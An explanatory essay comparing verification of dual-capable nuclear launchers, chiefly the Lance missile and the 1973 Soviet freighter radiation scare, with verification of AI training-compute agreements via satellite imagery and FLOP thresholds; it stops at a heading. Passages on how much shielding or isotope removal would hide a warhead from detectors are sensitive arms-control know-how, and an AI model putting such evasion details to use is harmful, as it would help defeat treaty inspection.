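# Dual-capable launchers and the verification problem, from the Lance missile to general-purpose AI compute

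## What has to be verified when one platform serves two purposes

A dual-capable launcher is a vehicle, ship or aircraft that can deliver either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Such launchers are as old as nuclear weapons. The B-29, the bomber that attacked Hiroshima and Nagasaki, first carried conventional bombs, and Cold War armies fielded missiles such as the Lance with warheads of both kinds. An outside observer with a clear photograph of a missile launcher may be able to identify its type, but cannot see which kind of warhead is inside the missile.

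Large AI data centres pose a similar problem. A satellite photograph shows long halls, cooling plant and power lines, but it does not show whether the chips inside are running a chatbot for paying customers or training a model that an international agreement forbids.

A platform is equipment that carries or runs something else, whether a launcher, a ship, an aircraft or a computing cluster (many AI chips linked to work on one task). A launcher carries a payload, here a nuclear or conventional warhead. A cluster runs a workload, which is whatever computation it is doing at a given time. It does this for its operator, the company or state that owns or runs the cluster.

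### Four questions about a platform

Arguments over whether anyone could verify how a dual-purpose platform is used tend to conflate four questions. Each requires different evidence, and a good answer to one can be useless for answering another.

| | Missile launcher | AI cluster | What a satellite image offers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existence | Is there a launcher here? | Is there a cluster here? | Usually a firm answer, once someone looks in the right place |
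| Capability | Could it carry a nuclear warhead? | How much computation could it do? | A partial answer or an estimate |
| Present use | Which warhead is on it now? | What is it computing now? | Very little |
| Future use | Could its crew change the warhead, and will they? | What will its operator run next? | Almost nothing directly |

Intelligence agencies can establish that a platform exists and still be wrong about its present use. In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union shipped about eighty coastal-defence cruise missiles to Cuba, along with nuclear warheads for them. *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton 2020) recounts that US intelligence spotted the missiles but judged them conventional. US plans for invading the island seriously underestimated its defences.

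North Korea seems to have misjudged what an aircraft could carry, not just what it had on board. In 2017 the United States flew B-1B bombers around the Korean Peninsula as a show of conventional force. The B-1B had lost its nuclear mission in 1994, and later modifications left it unable to carry nuclear weapons. Pyongyang nonetheless described one of the exercises as a "nuclear bomb dropping drill", though it may not have believed this.

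A type of aircraft can also be nuclear-capable when a particular aircraft of that type is not. When the United States sent B-29s to Europe during the Berlin blockade of 1948, its press releases called them "atomic-capable". In theory every B-29 was, but those aircraft had not been modified to carry an atomic bomb. Many systems could physically carry a nuclear weapon, but armed forces assign only some of them a nuclear role. Acton marks this distinction by reserving the term "dual-use" for weapons that have both nuclear and conventional warheads available.

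Future use is even harder to verify, because a correct finding about the present can become outdated. Christine Parthemore, in a chapter of Podvig's *Exploring Options for Missile Verification* (2022), separates the finding that a missile is not nuclear-armed at a given moment from the finding that it cannot carry a nuclear warhead. How long the first finding stays true depends on how easily a crew can swap warheads. If the two warheads are similar and the swap takes a few adjustments, it could be "both fast and imperceptible to other states", and an inspection would be poor evidence about the missile's status even a day later. If the swap requires physical changes to the launcher, special handling equipment and trained people moving between bases, other states have a chance of noticing the work and can sometimes photograph it.

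### How far satellites get

Ground-launched missiles and aircraft can stay in view for hours or days, and missiles even for weeks, so satellites can often confirm that they exist. The same is true of data centres. *Google Omaha*, an entry updated in September 2026 in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large data centres, records an operational site in Nebraska with an estimated 199,000 "H100-equivalents" of computing power (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip) and 237 megawatts of power for the computers. It lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as "speculative".

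So the entry establishes that the site exists, gives its approximate capability, and leaves uncertain who uses it, let alone what they compute there. It also projects that capability will grow to 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028, but doesn't predict what anyone will do with the extra chips.

Analysts infer the capability figure in steps. They identify the type of cooling in satellite images and count the cooling units and their fans, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes. They use the cooling to estimate how much power the computers can draw. They then combine that estimate with regulatory filings and what is known of chip supply and efficiency to estimate how much computing power the site holds. TechSpot reported the researchers' warning that a capacity estimate can be off by as much as a factor of two, depending on fan speed.

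The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that satellite images are much better for following construction than for following work at a finished site. The images cannot show the chips. Once a centre is running, little changes outside except the cars, which show only that staff have probably arrived. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a "large leap from locating a data center to determining how it is used".

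It is easy to confirm that a cluster stands at a known address, but hard to show that a country has no others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that the massive chillers of a large site are hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists, however, judges satellite imagery poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. The two claims are compatible because a big site is conspicuous to someone who already has a reason to look there. In November 2025, Epoch's map covered only an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The map was new and still expanding, so this figure doesn't measure what a determined intelligence agency could find.

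### Verification, and two ways to get it wrong

Verification means gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party is keeping an agreement. This is close to the definition in *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. The element of judgement distinguishes verification from monitoring, which builds up a general picture of what a state is doing that verification then tests against a specific promise.

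The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* divides the verification process into five parts. Treaty language defines what the parties may and may not do. Monitoring systems collect data, and analysts sort the data and compare sources. Political leaders then judge whether the other side is complying and, if they think it is not, try to resolve the matter with that side. Treaty language matters especially for a platform with two purposes, because it determines which of the four questions must be answered. Verifying a limit on the total number of launchers requires evidence of how many exist, while verifying a limit on nuclear-armed launchers requires evidence about payloads, which is far harder to get.

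The evidence comes mainly from national technical means and on-site inspections. National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and electronic listening systems, which monitor the other country from outside without its help. States would run them even without a treaty. The term is also a euphemism for everything else that intelligence agencies collect. On-site inspections require a treaty. Inspectors visit places where equipment limited by the treaty is kept, under rules that both sides have agreed.

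An inspector who can get close enough to examine a payload can also learn things outside the treaty's scope. UNIDIR gives the example of chemical plants, where inspectors looking for weapons will normally see lawful production and may learn commercial secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, expects the same problem with AI, since one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so checking the restricted work could expose the rest.

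An observer can err in two directions. A false positive mistakes a permitted item or activity for the restricted one, as when an analyst judges a conventional missile to be nuclear. Soviet leaders would have made this error if they had believed that the B-29s of 1948 carried atomic bombs. A false negative is the reverse, as with the cruise missiles in Cuba.

When analysts cannot tell whether a weapon carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead, Acton argues, decision-makers tend to assume it is nuclear because that seems prudent. American officials did this with two types of Soviet aircraft during the Cuban crisis, on little direct evidence. This habit makes false positives, in which a conventional weapon is taken for a nuclear one, the greater worry in a crisis. A state that wrongly believes its opponent is preparing nuclear weapons may start preparing its own, which gives the opponent a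 real reason to react. False negatives are also dangerous, since a state might bomb missiles it takes for conventional and destroy part of a nuclear force, but leaders who fear an attack are less likely to make this mistake.

For a treaty inspector, a missed violation matters more than a false alarm. A false alarm usually leads to a complaint, an uncomfortable meeting and perhaps another visit, whereas a missed violation defeats the purpose of inspection. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains why weak verification encourages cheating. It deters less, gives cheats a better chance of finishing what they started, and gives even a reluctant party a reason to cheat first in case the other side does.

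Because violations are rare, even an accurate monitoring system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system flags 99% of forbidden training runs and 1% of permitted ones, and one run in a thousand is forbidden. Out of a thousand runs, it will raise about eleven alarms, and ten of them will be false. A government that treated each alarm as proof of a violation would usually accuse the innocent. The alarms may be useful only for deciding which runs to investigate further.

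No arrangement removes both errors, and UNIDIR holds that complete verifiability is neither achievable nor necessary. The usual test is whether the parties have a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. What counts as reasonable is a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

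### What an AI rule would count

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic that AI uses. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google makes its own kind, called TPUs. A cluster links many accelerators through a fast network. Baker and colleagues call a cluster large-scale when it has the computing power of thousands of high-end AI chips, and by early 2025 the biggest AI developers were approaching hundreds of thousands of chips. The largest sites use as much power as a small city and go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

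Clusters do two main kinds of AI work. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference uses a finished model to produce outputs, such as replies to a user, without changing the weights. A cluster resembles a dual-capable launcher because the same chips can do both. The resemblance is inexact because most training is itself permitted, so an observer who could tell training from inference would narrow the search without necessarily finding a violation.

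The unit in which people count training is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication. A run's total is a product of four quantities:

total FLOP = number of accelerators × peak operations per second of each × fraction of that peak achieved × seconds of running

Ten thousand accelerators, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP if they ran at 40% of that speed for 100 days. Half as many accelerators would need 200 days. Satellite-based estimates provide evidence about the number of accelerators and their peak speed, which together make up capability. They don't directly measure the fraction of peak speed achieved or the running time, and they don't show whether the computation went into one model or a hundred small ones.

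A training run is restricted if an agreement or law forbids it or requires the operator to declare it, usually because it exceeds a set number of FLOP. Some existing AI laws use thresholds of this kind. Daley considers a demanding hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any run above a given amount of computation on covered chips, and ban any such run that is undeclared or unmonitored. Baker imagines a stricter rule, under which an independent safety auditor would have to approve any run above the threshold in advance.

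A nuclear warhead contains uranium or plutonium whatever a treaty calls it, but a training run is restricted only because a rule defines it that way. If the parties moved the threshold, a lawful run could become a violation without any change in the cluster. The threshold may also be a poor measure of danger. Better algorithms extract more capability from the same number of FLOP, and Daley notes that models which reason at length during inference can gain new abilities without a new training run. Baker and colleagues therefore treat choosing a good rule as a separate problem from checking compliance with it. The experience with launchers bears mainly on the second problem, whether an outsider could tell if a cluster's operator was obeying a given rule.

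## The Lance missile: one launcher, nuclear or conventional warheads

Lance was a short-range ballistic missile that the US Army kept in Europe from 1973 until the early 1990s. The British, Belgian, Dutch, Italian and West German armies fielded it too. From 1978 the same launcher could fire it with either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. One of the US Army's handbooks for Lance crews is public, so researchers can work out in some detail which differences between the two warheads an outsider could have seen, and when.

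### The missile, its vehicles and its warheads

The missile was 6.1 metres long and 56 centimetres in diameter, according to *LTV MGM-52 Lance* (Parsch, 2001). Military Periscope, a weapons reference service, describes a conical nose, a cylindrical body and four triangular fins with twisted edges that made the missile spin. The missile came already loaded with liquid propellant, so the crew did not have to spend time fuelling it.

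Soldiers assembled each Lance from a main body (engine, fuel and guidance), a warhead section that bolted onto the front, and fins. *Army Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter of the *Nuclear Weapons Databook* that covers the arsenal as of 1983, lists five warhead sections for the missile: one nuclear, one conventional, and three for training and practice.

The usual launcher, the M752, was a tracked amphibious vehicle that carried one missile. A companion vehicle, the M688, carried two more and a hoist for transferring them to the launcher. Both were variants of the M113, a common American troop carrier, according to History of War's *MGM-52 Lance missile system*. A firing team normally had one of each vehicle, and so at most three missiles on hand.

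The nuclear warhead was the W70. *US Nuclear Stockpile*, another chapter of the *Databook*, describes three versions that entered service. The first two each had three yield settings, ranging from under 1 kiloton to 100 kilotons (a kiloton is the explosive energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). The third was an enhanced-radiation weapon, or "neutron bomb", designed so that its radiation would reach tank crews through their armour. It had two yield settings, one slightly below a kiloton and one slightly above. The chapter estimates that the United States had about 945 W70s in 1983, including about 380 neutron warheads. Parsch says the Army never issued the neutron version to field units.

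The conventional warhead, the M251, opened at a preset height and scattered bomblets over troops and light vehicles. The US Army Field Artillery School's *Lance Firing Team Leader's Handbook* (1983) gives their number as 825. History of War gives 836, but the handbook is probably more reliable because it comes from the people who trained the crews. A later version carried about 580 grenades that penetrated better and failed less often. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Lance was not accurate enough to hit military units with a single explosive charge, so only a warhead that scattered bomblets made sense against them.

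### The conventional warhead came second

The Army's original 1962 concept for Lance called for a missile that could deliver a 1,000-pound nuclear, chemical or conventional warhead, according to *Lance Presentation*, a history of the programme from the University of Alabama in Huntsville. But by the time the Army declared Lance ready in May 1972, it had cancelled the chemical and conventional versions. The first battalion reached Europe in September 1973 with nuclear warheads only. Work on a conventional warhead resumed in 1976, and the M251 entered service in 1978.

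For about five years, an observer who recognised an M752 in West Germany could infer that any live warhead on it was nuclear, but could not be sure that it carried a missile or that the missile was not a training round. After 1978, a live warhead could be either nuclear or conventional. The vehicle had not changed, so recognising it was no longer enough to tell which.

The nuclear and conventional rounds differed. The weights below come from *Army Nuclear Weapons*, and the other details come from the US Army Field Artillery School.

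| | Nuclear Lance | Conventional Lance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of missile | 2,900 lb (about 1,315 kg) | 3,400 lb (about 1,540 kg) |
| Range from a launcher at low altitude | 8 to 115 km | 8 to 75 km |
| Fins | Large | Small |
| Who could authorise crews to attach the warhead | Head of a major US command | Corps commander |
| If the crew lost contact with headquarters | Do not fire | Normally fire a timed mission, once at the firing point |

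Whether any of this was useful to an outsider depends on when it became visible.

### From the ammunition store to the firing point

Because the same specialised ammunition companies looked after all Lance parts, including both nuclear and conventional warheads, a satellite photograph of trucks at one of their supply points would not have shown which kind of warhead the trucks were collecting. Warheads, missile bodies and fins travelled in separate containers.

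Someone standing next to the nuclear container could have seen coloured squares, a part number, nine wire seals and a connector for the warhead's electronic lock, which kept the weapon unusable until someone entered a code. A nuclear warhead also came with a custody receipt, which an officer signed each time the warhead changed hands. The handbook does not describe the markings on the conventional container, so it is hard to say from how far away a person could have told the two apart. An inspector allowed to read the labels and compare serial numbers could have identified which was which, at least if the labels were accurate.

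Crews attached the warhead to the missile in the field, on either vehicle or on the ground, under a large camouflage net called the "Big Top". The School advised posting the entry guards just inside the net to keep them out of sight, and warned that the net's height made it conspicuous. Surveillance by satellite or aircraft might have detected the net and shown that a Lance unit was at work, but it would not have shown which warhead was underneath.

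According to the handbook, the battery stored nuclear rounds in the centre of its position, inside an area where guards counted everyone who entered. This guarded area was probably the best clue available to an observer on the ground, but it would have been evidence only that the battery had nuclear warheads, not that one was on a launcher.

Under the net, an inspector could have looked at the warhead section. The nuclear one had an aluminium shell with a coating that burned away in flight to keep it cool, four yellow squares near the joint with the missile, and a small door over the controls. It is less clear whether its outline differed from that of the M251, because neither the handbook nor the *Databook* compares their shapes. The *Databook* does describe an older nuclear weapon, the W33 artillery shell, as similar in size and appearance to conventional eight-inch shells.

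The School told crews never to move until they had put canvas covers over the launcher and the reload vehicle, because an enemy who could see whether a missile was aboard would gain useful intelligence. A person by the roadside could still recognise the vehicles as belonging to a Lance unit, and the handbook assumes that an enemy would. But with the covers on, an observer could not see whether the launcher was loaded, let alone which warhead the missile carried.

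A team with a nuclear round carried extra items: keys, custody papers, explosives to destroy the warhead if the enemy was about to capture it, and sometimes a decoder for the lock. All of these fitted inside vehicles the team would have had anyway.

The difference in fin size between nuclear and conventional missiles became visible only at the firing point, when the crew took off the covers and fitted the fins. It is the only external difference between finished missiles that these sources document. *Army Nuclear Weapons* gives Lance a reaction time of 15 minutes, so a satellite would have had to pass overhead in a short interval, under a clear sky, with cameras sharp enough to measure a fin. A soldier hidden in the trees with binoculars had a better chance of seeing the difference, but even then the warning would have come minutes before launch, too late to ask the other side what it was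 doing.

### Why weight and range helped so little

The conventional missile was about 500 pounds, or some 17 per cent, heavier than the nuclear one. An inspector could have detected the difference by hanging the missile from a hoist with a scale. The extra weight, roughly that of three soldiers, would have been hard to notice from outside, because the missile sat in a tracked vehicle weighing several tonnes, along with fuel, tools and crew.

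Weight is not hard to fake either. Early test versions of Lance carried ballast in the warhead section, and Parsch reports that removing it was one of the ways engineers extended the missile's range. A state that wanted its nuclear missiles to weigh the same as its conventional ones could have tried adding ballast to the nuclear ones, though this would have shortened their range.

The difference in range had a more basic limitation. Both rounds could reach any target between 8 and 75 kilometres away, so for most of the distances at which a Lance crew might fire, range did not separate them. Only between 75 and 115 kilometres did a shot have to be nuclear. (From launchers sited above 1,000 metres the two limits rose to 81 and 133 kilometres.)

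A launcher's position before launch was weak evidence of which warhead it would fire. A conventional round would be useless if every worthwhile target was more than 75 kilometres away, but the launcher was mobile, and an observer might have seen it in hiding or on its way to somewhere else. A launcher close to the front could have been preparing to fire either warhead.

Once the missile was in flight, if radar tracking projected an impact point 100 kilometres from the launcher, that would have been strong evidence of a nuclear warhead. At three times the speed of sound, roughly a kilometre per second, such a missile would have landed within a few minutes. For a shorter shot, the defender might not have known which type of warhead the missile carried until it exploded.

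### What the stockpile could tell an observer

An observer who cannot see a launcher's warhead cannot work out the chance that it is nuclear from the stockpile alone. Suppose the observer knows that an army has 90 Lance launchers in Europe, with 700 nuclear warheads and 300 conventional ones for them. Seventy per cent of the warheads are nuclear, but a launcher that drives past does not necessarily have a 70 per cent chance of carrying one.

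Lance crews loaded the warheads they were ordered to load. The US Army Field Artillery School sets out four standard postures for a team with one missile on the launcher and two on the reload vehicle. In the first, all three missiles were conventional. In the second, only one of the reloads was nuclear. In the third, the missile on the launcher and one of the reloads were nuclear, and in the fourth, all three were. A commander could therefore change the type of warhead on the launcher by changing the posture, without adding warheads to the stockpile or removing any.

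The right calculation starts from the probability of each posture. If the observer judges from the political situation that the first posture has a probability of 60 per cent, the second 25, the third 10 and the fourth 5, the chance that the launcher has a nuclear round is 10 + 5 = 15 per cent, because it has one only in the third and fourth postures. During a crisis the same observer might reasonably arrive at 80 per cent, even though the stockpile is 70 per cent nuclear in both cases.

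The error grows when the observer looks at several launchers. Launchers under one commander tend to change posture together, although the School notes that batteries within a battalion could also be in different postures. A US Lance battalion had six launchers. If the observer treats each one as having an independent 70 per cent chance of a nuclear warhead, the chance that none has one is 0.3 to the sixth power, or less than one in a thousand. Yet none has one if the whole battalion is in the first posture.

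The number of warheads an army holds can limit how many of its launchers could be carrying nuclear ones. Ninety launchers with two reloads each have room for 270 missiles. The army in this example has enough nuclear warheads for all 270, and enough conventional ones too, so any mix is possible. If it had only 30 nuclear warheads, the observer would know that at least 60 launchers were not carrying one. Stock figures start to narrow the possibilities for the launchers when there are fewer nuclear warheads than launchers, and if there are no nuclear warheads, they show that no launcher is carrying one.

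Even a correct finding about which type of warhead a launcher carried might soon have been out of date. In the second posture, a team with a conventional missile on its launcher had a nuclear one on the vehicle next to it and a hoist to swap them. If the nuclear round was still packed in its boxes, the Army's standard drill allowed four hours for everything from checking the vehicles and unpacking the warhead to firing and driving away.

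### How planners saw the problem in 1969

American analysts had already faced the same difficulty with Soviet rockets. In September 1969 officers and weapons scientists held a secret conference in New Mexico, recorded in Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Proceedings of the Tactical Nuclear Weapons Symposium*. John Ord, of the Army's Foreign Scientific and Technical Center, briefed them on the FROG, a family of Soviet battlefield rockets. Three models looked identical except for their warheads. Ord's colleagues had studied the shapes of the nose sections and worked out where a nuclear device and its fuses might fit.

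They used these methods to sort the rockets into types. They believed that one model, the FROG-4, was non-nuclear, partly because the Soviet Union had deployed few and had another model for the job. But in estimating how many nuclear rockets a Soviet unit could fire, Ord could only caution that not all the warheads would necessarily be nuclear.

Francis Armbruster of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, gave a talk at the same conference called "The Dual Capability Dilemma: A Solution". The recording failed, but the surviving slides and discussion show that his dilemma was about how to deploy troops rather than how to verify launchers. NATO's troops had to be ready for both a conventional attack and a nuclear strike, which called for different deployments because soldiers who spread out to survive nuclear weapons are badly placed to stop a mass of tanks.

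Armbruster proposed that each company bring a digging machine and build eight bunkers out of corrugated pipe, far enough apart that a typical nuclear weapon would destroy only one. Soldiers could then hold a conventional front without being an easy nuclear target. Armbruster estimated the cost for the US Seventh Army at $15 million to $24 million. An Army engineer in the audience thought that soldiers could build the bunkers faster and more cheaply. A general, Alvin Cowan, said that NATO's European members could not afford to convert their nuclear-armed fighters for conventional bombing.

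None of this concerns how an enemy would tell one warhead from another, so Armbruster's paper is neither an early warning about Lance nor a solution to the verification problem. Elsewhere at the conference, General David Burchinal, a senior American commander in Europe, doubted that the Soviet side could recognise NATO strikes as limited to small nuclear weapons, and thought it might be fatal to count on matching restraint. He was talking about what an enemy could infer after nuclear weapons had exploded, and it is even harder to infer what a launcher contains beforehand.

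### Did Lance defeat inspection?

No arms control agreement is known to have given foreign inspectors access to a Lance payload, so the missile's concealment was never tested by inspection. The INF Treaty of 1987 did send inspectors to missile sites, but it covered only missiles with ranges of at least 500 kilometres, far beyond Lance's range. Any claim that Lance could defeat inspection therefore has to rest on the missile's design.

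It was very hard to tell from a distance which type of warhead a Lance carried, because crews kept the missile covered and fitted its distinctive fins at the last moment. They did this to survive on a battlefield, but it would have hindered a treaty monitor just as much. An inspector allowed to lift the canvas, weigh the missile and open the access door would have had a much better chance of identifying the warhead, and could also have checked for radiation from the W70's plutonium.

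Visual inspection alone might not have been enough to identify a warhead. The Army trained its crews on a dummy nuclear warhead, the M240, which resembled the real one so closely that the School devoted a chapter to telling them apart. The dummy had bronze squares where the real warhead had yellow ones, drain holes in the underside, gold tape on some cables and the word "INERT" near the joint. A treaty inspector who relied on paint and labels could have mistaken the dummy for a weapon. Nobody seems to have tested whether a nuclear warhead could have been disguised as an M251 as easily.

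The main obstacle to inspecting the warhead was getting permission. The handbook refers readers to classified manuals for the W70's yields and some of its disabling procedures. The U.S. Army kept those facts from many of its own soldiers, so it was unlikely to let Soviet officers handle the warhead. The Soviet army had the same reasons to refuse American officers.

### Withdrawal without verification

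NATO decided in 1983 to modernise its short-range nuclear weapons, and Lance's planned nuclear successor, the "follow-on to Lance", became the most disputed part of the plan. Larsen (1991), in *The Politics of NATO Short-Range Nuclear Modernization 1983-1990*, describes a split between the United States and Britain on one side and West Germany and several other European allies on the other. President George H. W. Bush cancelled the missile on 3 May 1990. The revolutions in Eastern Europe had made that decision much easier, but Larsen argues that pressure from the allies and within Washington had been building before them.

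The United States removed the existing warheads soon afterwards. On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that it would withdraw and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads. On 5 October the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps. In these pledges, known as the presidential nuclear initiatives, each government said unilaterally what it would do and invited the other to respond. This was far quicker than negotiating a treaty, but it gave neither side the right to inspect the other's warheads or check its count.

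The Army began deactivating Lance in 1991 and finished in June 1992. Parsch attributes the speed partly to a replacement, ATACMS, a new missile with only conventional warheads. Some of the remaining Lances later served as targets.

Other governments could watch the Lance battalions disband, but they could not see whether every W70 warhead had left its bunker or whether anyone had dismantled the warheads. The United States was equally unable to confirm what had happened to the Soviet warheads. Eliminating all these warheads would have removed any doubt about what a launcher carried, but each side had to rely on its own intelligence and the other's word that they were gone.

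## Radiation detectors: the 1973 alert and the 1989 Black Sea test

Some of the radiation from a nuclear warhead passes through the missile's skin. A conventional warhead contains no plutonium or enriched uranium and emits nothing comparable. An inspector with the right detector could therefore have told a nuclear Lance from a conventional one without opening it, but only from close enough, at a distance that depends on the warhead, the detector and the surroundings. The United States almost certainly misread a radiation signal during a war in 1973, and in 1989 American and Soviet scientists tested their detectors on a real warhead.

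### What a warhead emits

In *Detecting Nuclear Warheads*, Fetter, Frolov and colleagues (1990) calculated how far away a detector could pick up a warhead. As far as these American and Soviet scientists knew, every nuclear weapon contained at least several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both metals are radioactive, and two of their emissions, neutrons and gamma rays, travel far enough to be useful.

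Weapon-grade plutonium emits 56,000 neutrons per kilogram per second, and 55,000 of them come from plutonium-240, an impurity that makes up about 6 per cent of the material. Plutonium-240 nuclei split on their own and release neutrons far more often than nuclei of plutonium-239, the form that weapon designers want. Weapon-grade uranium emits fewer than two neutrons per kilogram per second.

Uranium and plutonium emit gamma rays, which are high-energy photons. Each radioactive isotope emits them at its own set of energies, so a detector that measures energy precisely can identify the isotope. However, heavy metals absorb gamma rays well, so the number that escape depends on what surrounds the core. *Fissile Materials and Weapon Design* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990) attributes the type and strength of the radiation to the material, and the amount that escapes to the weapon's design.

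The scientists modelled four imaginary warheads, each with a core of either 4 kilograms of plutonium or 12 kilograms of enriched uranium. A heavy metal shell surrounded the core, made of either tungsten or depleted uranium, the material left over from enrichment. Both plutonium models emitted about 400,000 neutrons per second. The model with a uranium core and a depleted-uranium shell emitted 1,400 per second, but its gamma rays could be detected from several metres away.

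The model warhead with a uranium core in a tungsten shell emitted only 30 neutrons per second, and so few gamma rays that natural radiation exceeded both signals even at the warhead's surface. The scientists designed this model as a worst case. They did not believe that either superpower had such a warhead, but acknowledged that someone could probably build one.

### How quickly the signal fades

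Neutrons from a warhead spread out in all directions. At a distance of r metres they cross a sphere with an area of 4πr² square metres, so for the plutonium models the number crossing each square metre per second is

flux = 400,000 / (4πr²)

Cosmic rays produce a background of about 50 neutrons per square metre per second at sea level. The table applies these figures to the larger of two detectors in *Detecting Nuclear Warheads*, a 100-kilogram instrument with an area of 0.3 square metres that registers 14 per cent of the neutrons reaching it. The background alone gives this detector about 126 counts a minute.

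| Distance from warhead | Neutrons per square metre per second | Compared with background | Extra counts in one minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 m | 31,800 | 640 times as strong | about 80,000 |
| 10 m | 318 | 6 times as strong | about 800 |
| 100 m | 3.2 | one-sixteenth as strong | about 8 |

The signal and the background are equal at about 25 metres. Detection is still possible farther out, but it requires a longer count. At 100 metres, the warhead adds 8counts in a minute to a background of 126. That background typically varies at random by about 11 counts, the square root of 126, so the extra 8 would go unnoticed. Over an hour, the warhead adds about 480 counts to a background of 7,560, which typically varies by 87. That is just enough to meet the scientists' threshold for a detection, which was five times the typical variation. Doubling the range requires counting for sixteen times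 as long.

Counting for an hour helps only if the background radiation stays steady and the operator knows its level. The background can be several times stronger near the poles or at high altitude, and up to a hundred times stronger beside a nuclear reactor. The scientists therefore treated their longest detection ranges as theoretical maxima.

Shielding shortens the range further. To hide a plutonium model from a hand-held detector one metre away for one minute, a cheat would need to surround the warhead with about 20 centimetres of lithium hydride, which would weigh at least 300 kilograms. That is more than a fifth of the weight of a complete nuclear Lance missile, and too much for most deployed weapons. But a cheat could take the warhead off the missile and keep it in a shielded room until the inspectors had left. A cheat could also remove almost all the plutonium-240, at a cost of one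 to several million dollars per warhead.

### A Soviet freighter in 1973

In October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, the United States detected what looked like radiation from a Soviet freighter bound for Egypt. American officials concluded that the Soviet Union was sending nuclear warheads to Egypt. In *The United States’ Nuclear and Non-Nuclear Weapons Are Dangerously Entangled*, Acton and Blanchette (2019) judge that the officials were almost certainly wrong.

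The ship was the *Mezhdurechensk*, a cargo vessel built in 1965. It passed through the Turkish straits on 22 October and was in Alexandria by the 25th, according to the CIA's *Soviet Nuclear Weapons in Egypt?* (1973), a memorandum written on 30 October. Censors removed the details of the sensor before releasing the memorandum. The Bosporus is about 700 metres wide at its narrowest, so a portable detector on the shore would have been too far from a ship in mid-channel to pick up the model plutonium warhead, though one in a small boat might have got close enough.

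The CIA took the reading more seriously because it had also confirmed that Scud missile equipment was in Egypt. The Scud was dual-capable and had a range of 160 nautical miles (about 300 kilometres). With a conventional warhead, it was too inaccurate to be much use against military targets, though it could threaten cities. The Scuds offered a reason for the supposed warheads to be in Egypt, and the radiation reading made the missiles look more dangerous, but finding Scuds there was not independent evidence that any nuclear warhead had arrived.

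On the night of 24–25 October the United States put its forces around the world on DEFCON 3, a heightened state of readiness. The better-known reason was a message from Moscow. In his memoirs, quoted by the Nixon Foundation (2014), President Richard Nixon called it "a scarcely veiled threat of unilateral Soviet intervention". On 26 October the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told reporters that "other indicators" had also contributed to the decision. Acton thinks Schlesinger was almost certainly referring to the supposed warheads.

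When the CIA declassified Nixon's intelligence briefings in 2016, the news agency JTA reported that the ship had caused the US alert, which probably overstates the ship's role. Acton accepts that the alert was a warning to Moscow not to send troops, and argues that the radiation reading was a second reason for it.

The CIA soon became less confident. Its 26 October briefing for the president, excerpted by the news service Enterprise, described the ship as "probably carrying nuclear weapons". By 30 October the CIA called this at least a possibility and cautioned against treating the evidence as "a strong presumptive case". The *Mezhdurechensk* had never been known to carry nuclear weapons. It had apparently sailed without a naval escort through a war zone where other Soviet ships had been damaged or sunk, although Moscow could have flown warheads in faster and more safely. The only known Soviet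 shipment of nuclear weapons outside the Warsaw Pact had been to Cuba, where the stakes were much higher. On 2 November the CIA's *Soviet Military Options in the Middle East* (1973) still discussed what would follow "if" the weapons were there.

Later tests gave another reason for doubt. The historian Jeffrey Richelson, whom Acton cites, found that this type of detector often registered radiation when there was none. Since warhead shipments abroad were so rare, most alarms from such a detector would probably be false, so the CIA's doubts about the ship and the voyage deserved more weight than the reading.

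Soviet and Russian officials have never confirmed the shipment. Within months of the Soviet Union's collapse, former officials told Americans about the nuclear cruise missiles in Cuba, which US intelligence had misjudged, but nobody came forward with a similar story about Egypt. A former Soviet official who wrote an account of the 1973 crisis denied that the leadership had even discussed such a deployment.

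According to an older magazine report, TIME's *Violent Week*, the Soviet Union dispatched warheads on 13 October and the United States detected them in the Bosporus on the 15th. Unless TIME's sources meant a different ship, these dates conflict with the CIA's. The *Mezhdurechensk* was delivering military equipment in Alexandria on 15 October, and the suspicious voyage came a week later. TIME also reported that some senior officials in Washington denied knowing of any warheads. The case that no warheads were shipped is much stronger than the case that they were, though it would be stronger still if the original sensor records were public.

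Even if the reading was false, it had consequences. The Soviet Union may have responded to the American alert with a preliminary order to the missile forces that needed the most time to prepare. *Multipolar Nuclear Dynamics in the Middle East* (2008), a study that the Pentagon released, concludes that Israelis misinterpreted American intelligence about the Scuds and overestimated the threat from the alleged warheads. Acton and Blanchette consider an exact repeat of 1973 unlikely because the United States has become much better at detecting warheads since then.

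### A real warhead in the Black Sea

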